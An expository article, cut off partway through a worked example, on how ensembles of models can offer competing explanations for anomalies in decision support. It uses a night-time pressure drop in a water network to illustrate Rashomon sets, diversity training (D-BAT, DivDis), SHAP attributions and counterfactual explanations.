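# Ensembles of models as a source of competing explanations for anomalies in AI decision support

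## What an ensemble does when something unexpected happens

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, that work on the same task and whose outputs people or software compare or combine. Engineers build most ensembles to make predictions more accurate, but an ensemble can also help when a decision support system encounters an event it did not predict. The members can then provide competing explanations of the cause, and the pattern of agreement among them can indicate that the system's output is uncertain. The main limitation is that members often make the same mistake and so agree on a wrong explanation.

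### A pressure drop at night

Suppose pressure at one sensor in a town's water network falls at three in the morning and stays down. It should be near its daily maximum, because pressure peaks when people draw the least water, as *Minimum Night Flow Estimation in District Metered Areas* (2024) describes. The utility runs three models on its sensor readings. A model of the pipe hydraulics attributes the fall to a leak, a model of how sensors drift and fail attributes it to a faulty sensor, and a model that forecasts consumption attributes it to unusual demand, such as a factory filling a tank. The operator on duty has to decide whether to send out a crew to dig.

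The fall in pressure is an anomaly, meaning an event or reading that departs from what the system's models of normal behaviour predict. Calling it an anomaly does not identify its cause. In *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies*, Melnikov, Dorofieiev and colleagues (2025) list changing demand, ageing and clogged pipes, altered pump and valve settings, and sensor malfunctions among the possible causes in water networks. Whether a reading counts as an anomaly also depends on how normal is defined. In *Analyzing Shapley Additive Explanations to Understand Anomaly Detection Algorithm Behaviors*, Levy, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out that some detectors measure how far a reading lies from other data while others estimate how probable it is, so one detector can flag a reading that another passes.

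A hypothesis is a possible cause, described specifically enough to test. For example, "a leak of about 12 litres per second near this sensor" is a hypothesis because it implies lower pressure at neighbouring sensors and more water entering the district, and the operator can check for both. "Something is wrong near the station" is too vague to test. An explanation is a hypothesis together with the evidence offered for it.

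An attribution is narrower, describing only which inputs drove a model's output. Levy and colleagues compute attributions with SHAP, which divides a model's score among its inputs. For the consumption model, an attribution might give most of the weight to the hour and to the flow at the district's inlet. The operator can learn from this how the model produced its output, but not whether a factory really filled a tank.

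The three models and the screen that shows the operator their outputs form a decision-support system, which is software that informs a human decision with predictions, explanations or recommendations. Armed forces and hospitals use such systems too. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes military versions that take in many kinds of data, produce information for individual users and automate some of the steps that carry out a decision. One example highlights unusual adversary behaviour for a commander. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) clarifies which clinical functions fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. According to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency will also ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis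 or treatment.

Arthur Holland Michel argues in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, that a single recommendation is quick to read but can reduce the human's role. When a system merges several analyses into one output, the person who receives it may have nothing left to do but approve or reject it.

### Three uses of an ensemble

Researchers first used ensembles to improve accuracy by averaging, and much of the work on them still takes no explicit account of uncertainty, according to *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Averaging is meant to help because members err in different directions, so their errors partly cancel. In *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*, Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026) tried averaging on 25 years of hourly data from a French nuclear site, where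 river debris can clog the cooling-water filters and force a reactor to shut down. The plain average of scores from all 29 detectors they ran ranked in the top six. It needed no labelled failures to choose among the detectors, which makes it useful to a plant that cannot tell in advance which one will do best.

A more careful version, Bayesian model averaging, weights each model by the probability that it is the right one:

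$$P(y \mid E) = \sum_{i} P(y \mid M_i, E)\, P(M_i \mid E)$$

Here $y$ is the quantity to predict, $E$ the evidence and $M_i$ the $i$-th model. With equal weights, the town's three models might give the following (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Leak | Faulty sensor | Unusual demand | Estimated leak (litres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 12 |
| Sensor | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
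| Consumption | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4 |

The bottom row gives each cause one chance in three. A single model with no information would produce the same row, but an operator with three confident, incompatible accounts is in a very different position from an operator with none. The averaged leak is worse, because no member supports a leak of 4 litres per second. The same problem occurs in other fields. *Learning in an Uncertain World* (2016) reports that image models that must give one prediction often average over distinct possibilities and return an unrealistic blur. In a toy problem in *Anomaly Detection With Multiple-Hypotheses Predictions* (2018), the mean falls where the true outcomes almost never lie. Averaging also discards the link between each hypothesis and its evidence, which the operator needs in order to check anything.

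The alternative is to keep the members separate as rival hypotheses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar argument about science, where a blended prediction cannot replace an explicit theory. It suggests that future systems look for the single explanation, or the short list of explanations, that minimises the length of a two-part message, in which one part states the hypothesis and the other encodes the data given that hypothesis. A more complicated hypothesis is therefore better only if it fits the data well enough to shorten the second part by more than it lengthens the first.

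Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks*, built a system that considers demand surges, sensor faults and valve errors as alternatives to a leak. Given 250 simulated events that were not leaks, it treated one as a leak that required a crew, compared with 50 without the component that weighs the other causes. These competing explanations are hypotheses run through one hydraulic simulator, not separately built models, so the result supports considering several causes, whether or not an ensemble produces them.

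An ensemble's third use is to warn the operator when its members give different outputs for the same input. Models of nearly equal accuracy (statisticians call such a group a Rashomon set) can still disagree on individual cases. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) applies a rule under which the ensemble gives a prediction only if every member agrees and otherwise abstains, so some cases go without a prediction. Under that rule, the town's ensemble would abstain. The operator would learn that the case is ambiguous, but would not know what to inspect unless the system also displayed the three hypotheses.

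### What can lie behind an anomaly

The cause may be a real event in the network, and different events call for different responses. A leak may justify digging, which commits a crew and cannot be undone. Unusual demand may need only a telephone call and a wait. If a contractor has left a valve closed, someone has to go and open it.

The sensor may also be faulty. In that case a technician needs to replace it, and until then the operator should remove its channel from every model that uses it. The number of affected sensors is a good clue, because a fault affects one sensor while a leak can lower the pressure at several. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier based on this difference. For each alarm, the researchers looked for the most similar set of normal readings that would have raised no alarm. These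 differed from the actual readings mainly at the faulty sensor after a sensor fault, but at several sensors after a leak. On a small simulated network, 93 percent of the events that the classifier labelled as leaks were leaks, compared with 55 percent for the same kind of classifier using the raw prediction errors.

In the running example, only one sensor's reading changed, which favours the faulty-sensor hypothesis but does not prove it. Melnikov and colleagues say that typically 3 to 7 percent of network nodes have pressure sensors. A small leak can therefore be near one sensor but too far from the others to show above their noise.

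On the screen, corrupted data look much like a faulty sensor. The sensor works, but the reading goes wrong afterwards through a transmission error, a wrong time stamp or deliberate falsification, so replacing the sensor would not help. The operator has to compare the stored value with the sensor's own display. If someone has falsified the signal, other channels are suspect as well.

Finally, the network may be working normally and the fault may lie in the model. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, a difference known as distribution shift. *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (Risca, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) describes an everyday case on an industrial loom. When the loom stands idle,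 as it regularly does, its electrical readings drop towards a baseline, and detectors can flag this as abnormal. The team added a fixed rule that suppresses alerts when the machine carries no load. When the model is at fault, nothing in the field needs repair, but the operator should discount the model's other outputs too until someone has corrected or retrained it.

### From alarm to decision

A working system detects the anomaly, generates hypotheses, compares them with the data, ranks them, checks the leading ones and then supports a decision.

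Artelt and colleagues detect anomalies with an ensemble of "virtual sensors". Each member is a linear regression that predicts one sensor's reading from the recent readings of all the others. The system raises an alarm when any prediction differs from the measured value by more than a threshold, which the team sets using data from a period without faults.

The next step is to list the hypotheses. Mu and colleagues include a leak in each zone of the network, a demand anomaly, a sensor fault, a valve in the wrong state, and the possibility that nothing needs action. A cause missing from the list cannot be selected later. None of the town's three models can output a closed valve as an explanation, so if a closed valve is to blame, all three are wrong.

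To compare the hypotheses, the system of Mu and colleagues simulates each physical cause and calculates the pressure changes that the sensors should then show. It summarises the misfit as

$$\rho_h = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{r}_h \rVert}{\sigma \sqrt{m}}$$

where $\mathbf{r}_h$ holds the differences between observed and predicted changes under hypothesis $h$, $\sigma$ is the sensor noise and $m$ the number of sensors. A value near 1 means that the hypothesis fits to within the noise. A value far above 3 rules it out.

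Ranking needs a correction, because a flexible hypothesis can fit almost anything. A leak has two adjustable quantities, its place and its rate, while a demand anomaly has one. The score of each hypothesis is

$$\log P(h \mid \text{data}) = \log P_0(h) + \log L(h) - \tfrac{1}{2} k_h \log m - \log Z$$

with $P_0$ the prior probability, $L$ the likelihood (how well the hypothesis fits), $k_h$ the number of adjustable quantities and $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With 30 sensors, each extra quantity divides a hypothesis's probability by $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5, before normalisation. When Mu and colleagues removed this penalty, their system mistook demand anomalies for leaks nine times as often.

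If the leading hypotheses are still too close to choose between, the system can request a check, ideally a measurement for which they predict different results. In the town, it could start with the flow meter at the district's inlet, which is easy to check. A leak or a surge in demand would draw more water into the district, but a broken pressure sensor would not.

The system can act, gather more evidence, or abstain and hand the case to a person. Mu and colleagues measured how much the option to abstain matters. A baseline method that had to name a zone for every leak got 95 of 300 simulated leaks right. Their full system faced the same leaks mixed with 250 other events, acted on 223 of the 550, and was right in 214 of those. The two success rates are not directly comparable, since the full system chose which cases to act on, but a utility that pays for each excavation cares most about being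 right when it acts.

The same team then took 194 repair sites from a real city's records and simulated the pressure that each leak would have produced. The system recommended five excavations, three of them in the right district. Most of the leaks were too small for any ensemble to locate from the pressure readings, because the median signal was about 0.002 metres of water, against sensor noise of 0.15 metres. Measuring the night-time inflow to each district instead pointed to the correct district for 85 of the 194 leaks.

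People can also correct the system itself. Risca and colleagues turned the consensus of four detectors into readable rules, such as one that flags high current together with a sag in voltage, and domain experts removed the rules that matched known operating conditions. Before the experts' edits, the consensus had a ROC-AUC of 99.46, against 97.71 for the best single detector. ROC-AUC measures how well scores separate faults from normal operation (100 is perfect and 50 is chance). The other three detectors scored 45.77, 11.64 and 7.64, all worse than chance, so the result depended a good deal on a filter that removes detectors that disagree with the rest. The evidence is also limited because the data contained only three anomalous episodes.

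Two or more members can make the same mistake, and these shared errors threaten every step above. They can set off a false alarm across the whole ensemble or leave the true cause off every member's list. In the comparison and the ranking, a repeated mistake looks like independent support, and because the members agree, nothing prompts the system to request a check before the operator acts. At the French nuclear site, Parrino and colleagues found false alarms that recurred across their 29 detectors, two of them on dates when one reactor was undergoing a scheduled shutdown. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* reports X-ray images that its ensembles consistently misclassified. The town's three models would be vulnerable to a shared error if they had all learned what a normal night looks like from last year's data and the utility had since rerouted a main.

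## Building an ensemble whose members hold different hypotheses

The town's three models disagree because engineers designed each one around a different cause. The members of most ensembles instead learn the same task from the same records, so the builder has to make them differ in some other way. This is possible because more than one hypothesis usually fits a limited set of records.

### Why limited data leave several hypotheses open

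Suppose the utility trains a leak classifier on two inputs: whether pressure fell at sensor A, and whether it fell at the neighbouring sensor B. Every past leak was large and lowered both readings, and on normal nights neither reading fell. Four simple rules then classify every record correctly:

| Report a leak when | Neither fell (in the records) | Both fell (in the records) | Only A fell (new) | Only B fell (new) |
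|---|---|---|---|---|
| A falls | no leak | leak | leak | no leak |
| B falls | no leak | leak | no leak | leak |
| both fall | no leak | leak | no leak | no leak |
| either falls | no leak | leak | leak | leak |

On the night of the anomaly, only sensor A's reading fell. Two rules indicate a leak and two do not. Further testing on the old records cannot show which pair is right, because the readings from A and B always rose and fell together in those records.

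The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of new cases. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, can fit the training data and still label $n$ unfamiliar inputs in any of $q^n$ ways, where $q$ is the number of classes. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.) The table has two new cases and two classes, which allows four rules, while ten new cases would allow 1,024.

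*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) cites a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain inserted to treat it. A classifier can score well on such data by detecting the drain, but then do badly on patients who have not yet been treated. Ordinary training produces a model that uses one of the rules that fit the training data, and neural networks tend to learn the rule based on the simplest feature, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

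### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman described this problem in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, summarise Breiman's point: if several models fit the data equally well but imply different explanations, it is unclear which explanation to prefer. Later work turned the effect into a set with a definite boundary:

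$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a class of models, $L(f)$ is the loss of model $f$ on a given dataset, such as its error rate, $L^*$ is the lowest loss in the class and $\epsilon$ is the margin. If the best leak classifier is wrong on 5 percent of nights and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every classifier with an error rate of up to 6 percent. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) measures the margin from a chosen reference model instead of the best one. This suits a utility that already runs a satisfactory model and wants to know what equally good alternatives would output.

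The margin is a matter of judgement. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) favours making it as large as permitted, because that leaves more models to choose from. But a large margin also admits weak models. Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, sampled 100,000 models of Brazilian electricity consumption. About 82 percent had an average error of 7 percent or less, but only 4 percent met a limit of 5 percent. Under the looser limit, the underperforming models formed their own clusters, which an operator could have mistaken for separate explanations.

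Algorithms can list the whole Rashomon set for some simple model classes, including certain decision trees and scoring systems (*Allocation Multiplicity*, 2025). This is computationally infeasible for neural networks (*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, 2024), so researchers train a number of networks and keep those that perform within the set margin of the best model. The training method therefore determines which hypotheses they find.

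A large set of models can still have little variety. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick, 2026) gives the example of two inputs that carry identical information. The Rashomon set contains a model for each input, but the two models make the same predictions, so combining them gains nothing. The town's rules "A falls" and "B falls" also make the same predictions as long as the sensors' readings move together.

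### Varying the starting weights, data, inputs or algorithm

The simplest way to get several members is to train the same network repeatedly from different random starting weights, which produces a deep ensemble. Apicella and colleagues compared the effects of starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. On three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights generally left the fewest networks within the margin, but those networks often disagreed most in their predictions. Even when two of them predicted the same class, they tended to share fewer of their most important inputs. The differences were smaller on images. Sensor readings are tabular, so it makes sense to vary the starting weights first.

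Models trained from different starting points can still learn the same function. In a toy problem with three inputs, Lee and colleagues found that independently trained models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the inputs, so none represented a distinct hypothesis.

Resampling varies the data instead. In bagging, each member trains on a random sample of the records drawn with replacement, while subbagging uses a smaller sample drawn without replacement. Edelhertz and colleagues note that hiding part of the data from each member makes the members differ but also makes each of them worse. They tested classifiers that assign a cause of death from interviews with relatives. Subbagging made unstable classifiers considerably more stable, while an ensemble drawn from the Rashomon set helped only if its members made different predictions. Neither resampling method can supply a case missing from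 the records, so every sample of the town's records would still contain only nights on which both sensors fell or neither did.

Giving members different inputs solves the town's problem directly. If one member receives only sensor A's readings and another receives only sensor B's, they must give opposite answers when only one sensor's reading falls. However, neither member can learn a rule that needs both readings, such as "both fall".

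Members can also use different algorithms, which make different assumptions about the same data. Zuin and Veloso built such an ensemble to find overcharges in hospital bills for Unimed-BH, a Brazilian healthcare company. It combined regression models, autoencoders (networks that learn to reconstruct normal records) and isolation forests (which flag records that are easy to separate from the rest). The system gave more weight to members that had performed well on bills already audited. In a test on 31,355 bills, auditors following its ranking would have needed to check 10,219 to recover 90 percent of the money at stake, compared with 14,190 if all members had equal votes. Equal voting does not account for differences in quality, which can be large among members built on different assumptions.

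### Training members to disagree

None of these methods uses what one member has learned to steer the next. D-BAT, short for "diversity-by-disagreement training", does. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train a first model $h_1$ in the ordinary way and then choose a second by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(h_2(x),y) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{\tilde{x}\in D_u} A_{\tilde{x}}(h_1,h_2)\right)$$

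The first sum measures how badly $h_2$ fits the $N$ labelled training examples in $D$. The second is a penalty for agreeing with $h_1$ on $D_u$, a collection of unfamiliar inputs without labels, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that penalty. With two classes, 0 and 1, the penalty on one input is

$$A = -\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

where $p_1(1)$ is the probability that the first model assigns to class 1, and so on. The expression in brackets is the chance that the two models would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities.

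Suppose the town's first model has learned the rule "A falls". It gives a leak a probability of 0.95 when A falls and 0.05 when it does not. The utility also has unlabelled records of nights when only one of the two sensors fell. On a night when only A fell, a second model that also gives a leak 0.95 incurs a penalty of $-\log(0.095)$, or about 2.35, while one that gives it 0.05 incurs $-\log(0.905)$, or about 0.10. On nights when only B fell, the penalty is lower for a second model that predicts a leak. Of the four rules in the table, only "B falls" fits the old records and disagrees with the first model on both kinds of night.

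When the anomaly comes, the two members therefore give the operator different answers, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble might all have answered "A falls". Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds the alternative feature in this situation, where two binary features match perfectly in training. The proof requires unlabelled data containing different combinations of mismatched features. If the utility had data only from nights when A fell alone, the rule "both fall" would satisfy the penalty equally well.

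Experiments with D-BAT confirmed the effect on images. In one, the colour of a handwritten digit indicated its label during training but was random in the test. An ordinary model got 12.3 percent right, close to chance, and the better of two D-BAT models got 90.2 percent. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, accuracy in detecting tumours rose from 80.3 to 93.1 percent when the unlabelled images came from that hospital, and to 88.8 percent when they came from a different one. On photographs of household objects, D-BAT produced no clear gain for a single model.

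DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, has two stages. The first trains one network with several output layers, called heads, which share the rest of the network. Each head $f_i$ is a member, and training minimises

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i)$$

$L$ measures how badly a head fits the labelled data. $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero when knowing one head's prediction doesn't help predict the other's. $R$ discourages a head from giving nearly every input the same label. The method trains heads to make independent predictions rather than opposite ones, because a head that always outputs the reverse of another relies on the same feature.

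In the second stage, the system ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads differ on them, a person labels the top few, and the system keeps the head that gets most of those right. In the town, if engineers can establish what happened on one past night when only A fell, that label is enough to choose between "A falls" and "B falls". One label was also enough in an image experiment by Lee and colleagues, although they normally used 16. A decision-support system can keep both heads at first and show the operator both hypotheses until an inspection supplies the label.

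Selecting a head is useful only if one of the heads has learned the right hypothesis. Lee and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, then measured accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two scored 34.8 percent, and picking its better member with the same labelling procedure raised that only to 36.0. DivDis scored 82.4. On a set of celebrity portraits, DivDis did less well, scoring 55.0 percent against 81.1 for the best rival. That rival was tuned with group labels, and without them it scored 40.6.

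### What the unlabelled data must contain

Both methods depend heavily on the unlabelled data, but they need different kinds. If exactly one of the town's sensors fell on every unlabelled night, the rules "A falls" and "B falls" always give opposite answers. D-BAT rewards this pair, but DivDis penalises it as heavily as possible because each rule's answer perfectly predicts the other's. If all four combinations of sensor readings are equally common, the two rules are independent, so DivDis rewards them. D-BAT then also penalises the rules for agreeing on nights when both sensors fell or neither did, even though the labelled records require them to agree on those nights.

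Benoit and colleagues found this pattern in theory and in experiments on images. D-BAT did best when the shortcut feature always pointed to the wrong answer in the unlabelled data, while DivDis did best when the feature was right half the time. A method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the data departed from the mix that suited it best. To choose between the methods, a utility would need to know roughly how often its sensors are misleading, which it can hardly know before investigating the anomalies.

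The second-best combination of architecture and pretraining also scored up to 20 points lower than the best, and the best combination changed with the unlabelled data. With one unlabelled set, D-BAT reached 89.2 percent using a simple fully connected network and 56.7 percent using a ResNet18, a standard image network. With another set, the fully connected network reached 55.4 percent and the ResNet18 reached 77.0 percent.

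Adding members did not make up for a poor choice of network. On the bird images, D-BAT with a second-best network stayed at 57.1 percent as the ensemble grew from two to five members. Benoit and colleagues also prove that every member can fail to beat chance on unfamiliar inputs, even when there are almost twice as many members as inputs and every pair disagrees on at least half of them. Diversity alone therefore cannot ensure that any member captures the true cause, and the models also need assumptions that suit the problem.

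Many utilities have no stock of unlabelled anomalies at all. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, remove the need for one by encouraging members to disagree on difficult examples within the ordinary training data. Their method applies a version of the D-BAT penalty to every training example, with the weight

$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar{\ell}^{\,2}}$$

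where $\ell_n$ is the loss of the members' combined prediction on example $n$ and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average of that loss over the current batch. Examples that the ensemble gets badly wrong receive the most weight. Early in training, when the ensemble does badly on everything, the squared average in the denominator keeps all the weights low. The method also compares just one random pair of members at each step, which avoids a cost that would otherwise grow with the square of the ensemble's size.

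This made it practical to diversify an ensemble on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. On a test set of drawings and other renditions of the same objects, a single model got 44.7 percent right. Five members that differed in their training settings reached 46.5 percent when the team averaged their outputs, and five diversified members reached 48.7 percent. The gain is modest, and the method has a weakness that D-BAT avoids. Each training example has a known label, so when two members disagree on one, at least one is wrong.

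### Grouping models by their explanations

Predictions alone don't show whether two members hold different hypotheses, because members can disagree for trivial reasons or agree for different ones. Zuin and Veloso therefore choose members by their explanations as well as their accuracy. To build a Rashomon Ensemble, they train many decision trees, typically 100,000, each on a random subset of the inputs. They discard every tree whose loss exceeds that of a reference model by more than a set margin, and cluster the rest by their SHAP attributions. They then take a representative from each cluster and give it more inputs if these improve the ensemble and the representative stays in its cluster. The members' outputs are combined by a vote or by another model.

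The ensemble needs many trees because useful combinations of inputs are rare. Zuin and Veloso calculate that, with 100 inputs and at most ten per tree, they need about 60,000 random trees to be 95 percent sure that at least one includes a particular set of four inputs.

They compared the result with established methods on nine public datasets. The scores below are ROC-AUC:

| Task | Sampled trees within the margin | Rashomon Ensemble | Best other method |
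|---|---|---|---|
| Truck component failure | 12.4% | 91.1 | 88.8 |
| Heart disease | 50.3% | 83.9 | 83.4 |
| Wine quality | 8.9% | 80.5 | 80.4 |
| Nursery applications | 83.2% | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Breast tumours | 21.5% | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| Hospital readmission | 17.4% | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Gamma-ray signals | 19.4% | 84.8 | 89.7 |
| Artificial clusters (MADELON) | under 0.5% | 74.6 | 85.2 |
| Speed dating | under 0.5% | 63.2 | 80.1 |

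The method's only sizeable win was on truck failures. It did badly on the two tasks where hardly any trees came within the margin, and Zuin and Veloso attribute this to a shortage of contrasting explanations. That shortage does not explain the result on the gamma-ray task, where nearly a fifth of the trees came within the margin.

A stronger argument for the method is that experts can examine the ensemble's members one at a time. Zuin and Veloso worked with the steelmaker Aperam on slivers, a surface defect in stainless steel whose causes are hard to identify. They sampled about a million models, of which 63,374 beat a reference model that used every input. Metallurgists reviewed representative models and rejected the unrealistic ones, including some that implied adding enough carbon to change the type of steel. The plant turned the most relevant of the remaining patterns into production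 rules, and one type of sliver reportedly fell from 49 to 3 percent. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the plant may have contributed. Even so, the metallurgists could reject a bad hypothesis without retraining the other models, which a single blended model would not have allowed.

### The cost of diversity

A member trained to differ may be a worse hypothesis. If "A falls" were the correct rule for the town, D-BAT would still produce "B falls" as its rival. The rival would fit every old record, so those records could not show that it was worse. The operator could then lose time on an explanation that exists only because the training objective required a second one.

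In the most extreme case, from Rubinstein and colleagues, the five members of an ensemble gave five different labels to practically every image, including ordinary ones. This version of their ensemble was the best at detecting corrupted photographs, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 1.0 percent, compared with 85.5 percent for a standard ensemble. Its outputs could help to flag an unusual image, but they were useless as hypotheses about what the image showed. A more moderate version, tuned to detect unfamiliar kinds of object, had an accuracy of 82.9 percent on ordinary photographs.

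A member can also satisfy the penalty without learning anything new about the problem. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when distinguishing the unlabelled data from the training data is easier than finding another useful feature. If all of the town's unlabelled nights dated from after an upgrade that changed the format of the readings, the second model could learn to reverse the first model's answer whenever the new format appeared. The two members would then disagree about every new night, regardless of what had happened in the pipes.

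Requiring every member to stay within the margin excludes models that perform poorly overall, but it can admit one that performs poorly only on cases like the anomaly. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, observe that models with similar overall accuracy may disagree around a particular input because some are biased there. They detect and correct such biases with separate validation data, and across several datasets their corrections reduced disagreement while keeping accuracy competitive. The utility could do the same if it had labelled records of nights on which a single sensor fell. For a new kind of event, it has no such records and would have to judge the rival hypotheses by inspecting the network.

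## Turning each member's output into an explanation

Most members of an ensemble output only a score or a label. An output such as "Leak, 0.80" identifies a hypothesis, but the operator also needs to know which readings produced that score and what would have changed it. Shapley-value attribution, or SHAP, divides a model's output among its inputs. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the inputs that would have changed the output.

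### Dividing an output among the inputs

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models. The players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between the model's output for one case and its average output. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

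where $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs and $S$ is any subset that leaves out $i$. To find $v(S)$, the software keeps the actual values of the inputs in $S$, fills in the others from a sample of past records (the background data) and averages the model's outputs.

Suppose the town's hydraulic model has just two inputs, the pressure at sensor A and the hour. With invented numbers, its average outputs might be:

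| Inputs set to tonight's values | Average leak probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Hour only | 0.20 |
| Pressure only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Adding the pressure raises the output by 0.30 without the hour and by 0.60 with it, so the pressure's share is the average, 0.45. Adding the hour raises the output by 0.10 without the pressure and by 0.40 with it, so the hour's share is 0.25. The hour matters because the same pressure would be ordinary at breakfast time. The two shares add up to the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.80.

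An exact calculation needs $2^{d-1}$ subsets for each input. With 31 sensors ($d = 31$), that is more than a billion, so in practice the software uses random samples and its results can vary from run to run.

### Finding a change that would have mattered

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, defined a counterfactual as the altered input $x'$ that minimises

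$$\ell(h(x'), y') + C\,\theta(x', x)$$

Here $h$ is the model, $x$ the actual input and $y'$ the output the user wants instead. The first term penalises failure to reach $y'$, the second penalises large changes to $x$, and $C$ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when sensor A's reading is more than 12 metres of water below the pumping station's. The station reads 60 metres and A reads 44, a gap of 16. There would have been no alarm if A had read 48 or if the station had read 56. Both counterfactuals are correct, and each changes one reading by 4 metres, so the system has to show both or use another rule to choose between them.

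The operator may prefer a sentence to a list of numbers, and language models can write one. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which a second component extracts each input's rank, sign and value from the text and compares them with the original SHAP table. Such checks are worthwhile. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports that language models usually stated the predicted probability correctly but also produced "plausible falsehoods" that contradicted the SHAP values. On a student dataset, two models sometimes presented favourable inputs as risks when all three leading inputs pointed towards a pass. A fixed template such as "pressure at A: +0.45" reads less smoothly but avoids this problem.

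### Comparing detectors by their SHAP profiles

Attributions can also show whether two members use the data in similar ways. Levy and colleagues ran 14 anomaly detectors on 16 public datasets, half of them medical, each with 80 to 11,183 records. For every pair of detectors, they correlated the SHAP values on each record and averaged the results. They then measured how much the two detectors' anomalies overlapped by dividing the number of records both flagged by the number at least one flagged.

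Detectors with similar SHAP profiles tended to flag the same records. The correlation between profile similarity and overlap in flagged records averaged 0.67 across the datasets, but ranged from 0.84 on a lymphography dataset to −0.04 on one about vertebrae. A detector based on principal component analysis had a profile similarity of 0.80 and an overlap of 0.76 with a one-class support vector machine. COPOD, which estimates how improbable a record is, and LOF, which compares a record with its neighbours, had a similarity of 0.05 and an overlap of 0.25. A utility can check the correlation on its own data, since neither measure needs labelled anomalies.

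Levy and colleagues also built all 364 possible ensembles of three detectors. On 11 of the 16 datasets, diversity measured from SHAP values was a better guide to an ensemble's performance than diversity measured from outputs. But more diverse ensembles did worse on several datasets, and the average quality of the members usually mattered more than their diversity. An unusual SHAP profile is therefore a reason to test a detector for inclusion, but the detector must also perform well by itself.

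### One counterfactual for the whole ensemble

When several members raise an alarm, each has its own counterfactual, and these may be incompatible. Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2022), in *One Explanation to Rule them All*, looked for a single counterfactual that would silence every member. The members are virtual sensors like those described earlier. The method finds altered earlier readings $x'$ by solving

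$$\min_{x',\,\xi}\; \theta(x',x) + \lambda\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad |f_i(x') - y_i| \le \delta_i + \xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

where $f_i(x')$ is member $i$'s prediction, $y_i$ the current reading at its sensor and $\delta_i$ the tolerance. The slack $\xi_i$ is the amount by which the counterfactual misses that tolerance. Allowing slack, at a cost set by $\lambda$, ensures that the problem always has a solution.

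A small example shows why solving for all members at once matters. Sensors A, B and C normally read 50 metres, but A is stuck at 44. Each virtual sensor averages the earlier readings of the other two and raises an alarm if it is off by more than 2 metres. All three do so:

| Virtual sensor | Prediction | Current reading | Smallest change that silences it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 44 | lower B or C by 8 |
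| B | 47 | 50 | raise A or C by 2 |
| C | 47 | 50 | raise A or B by 2 |

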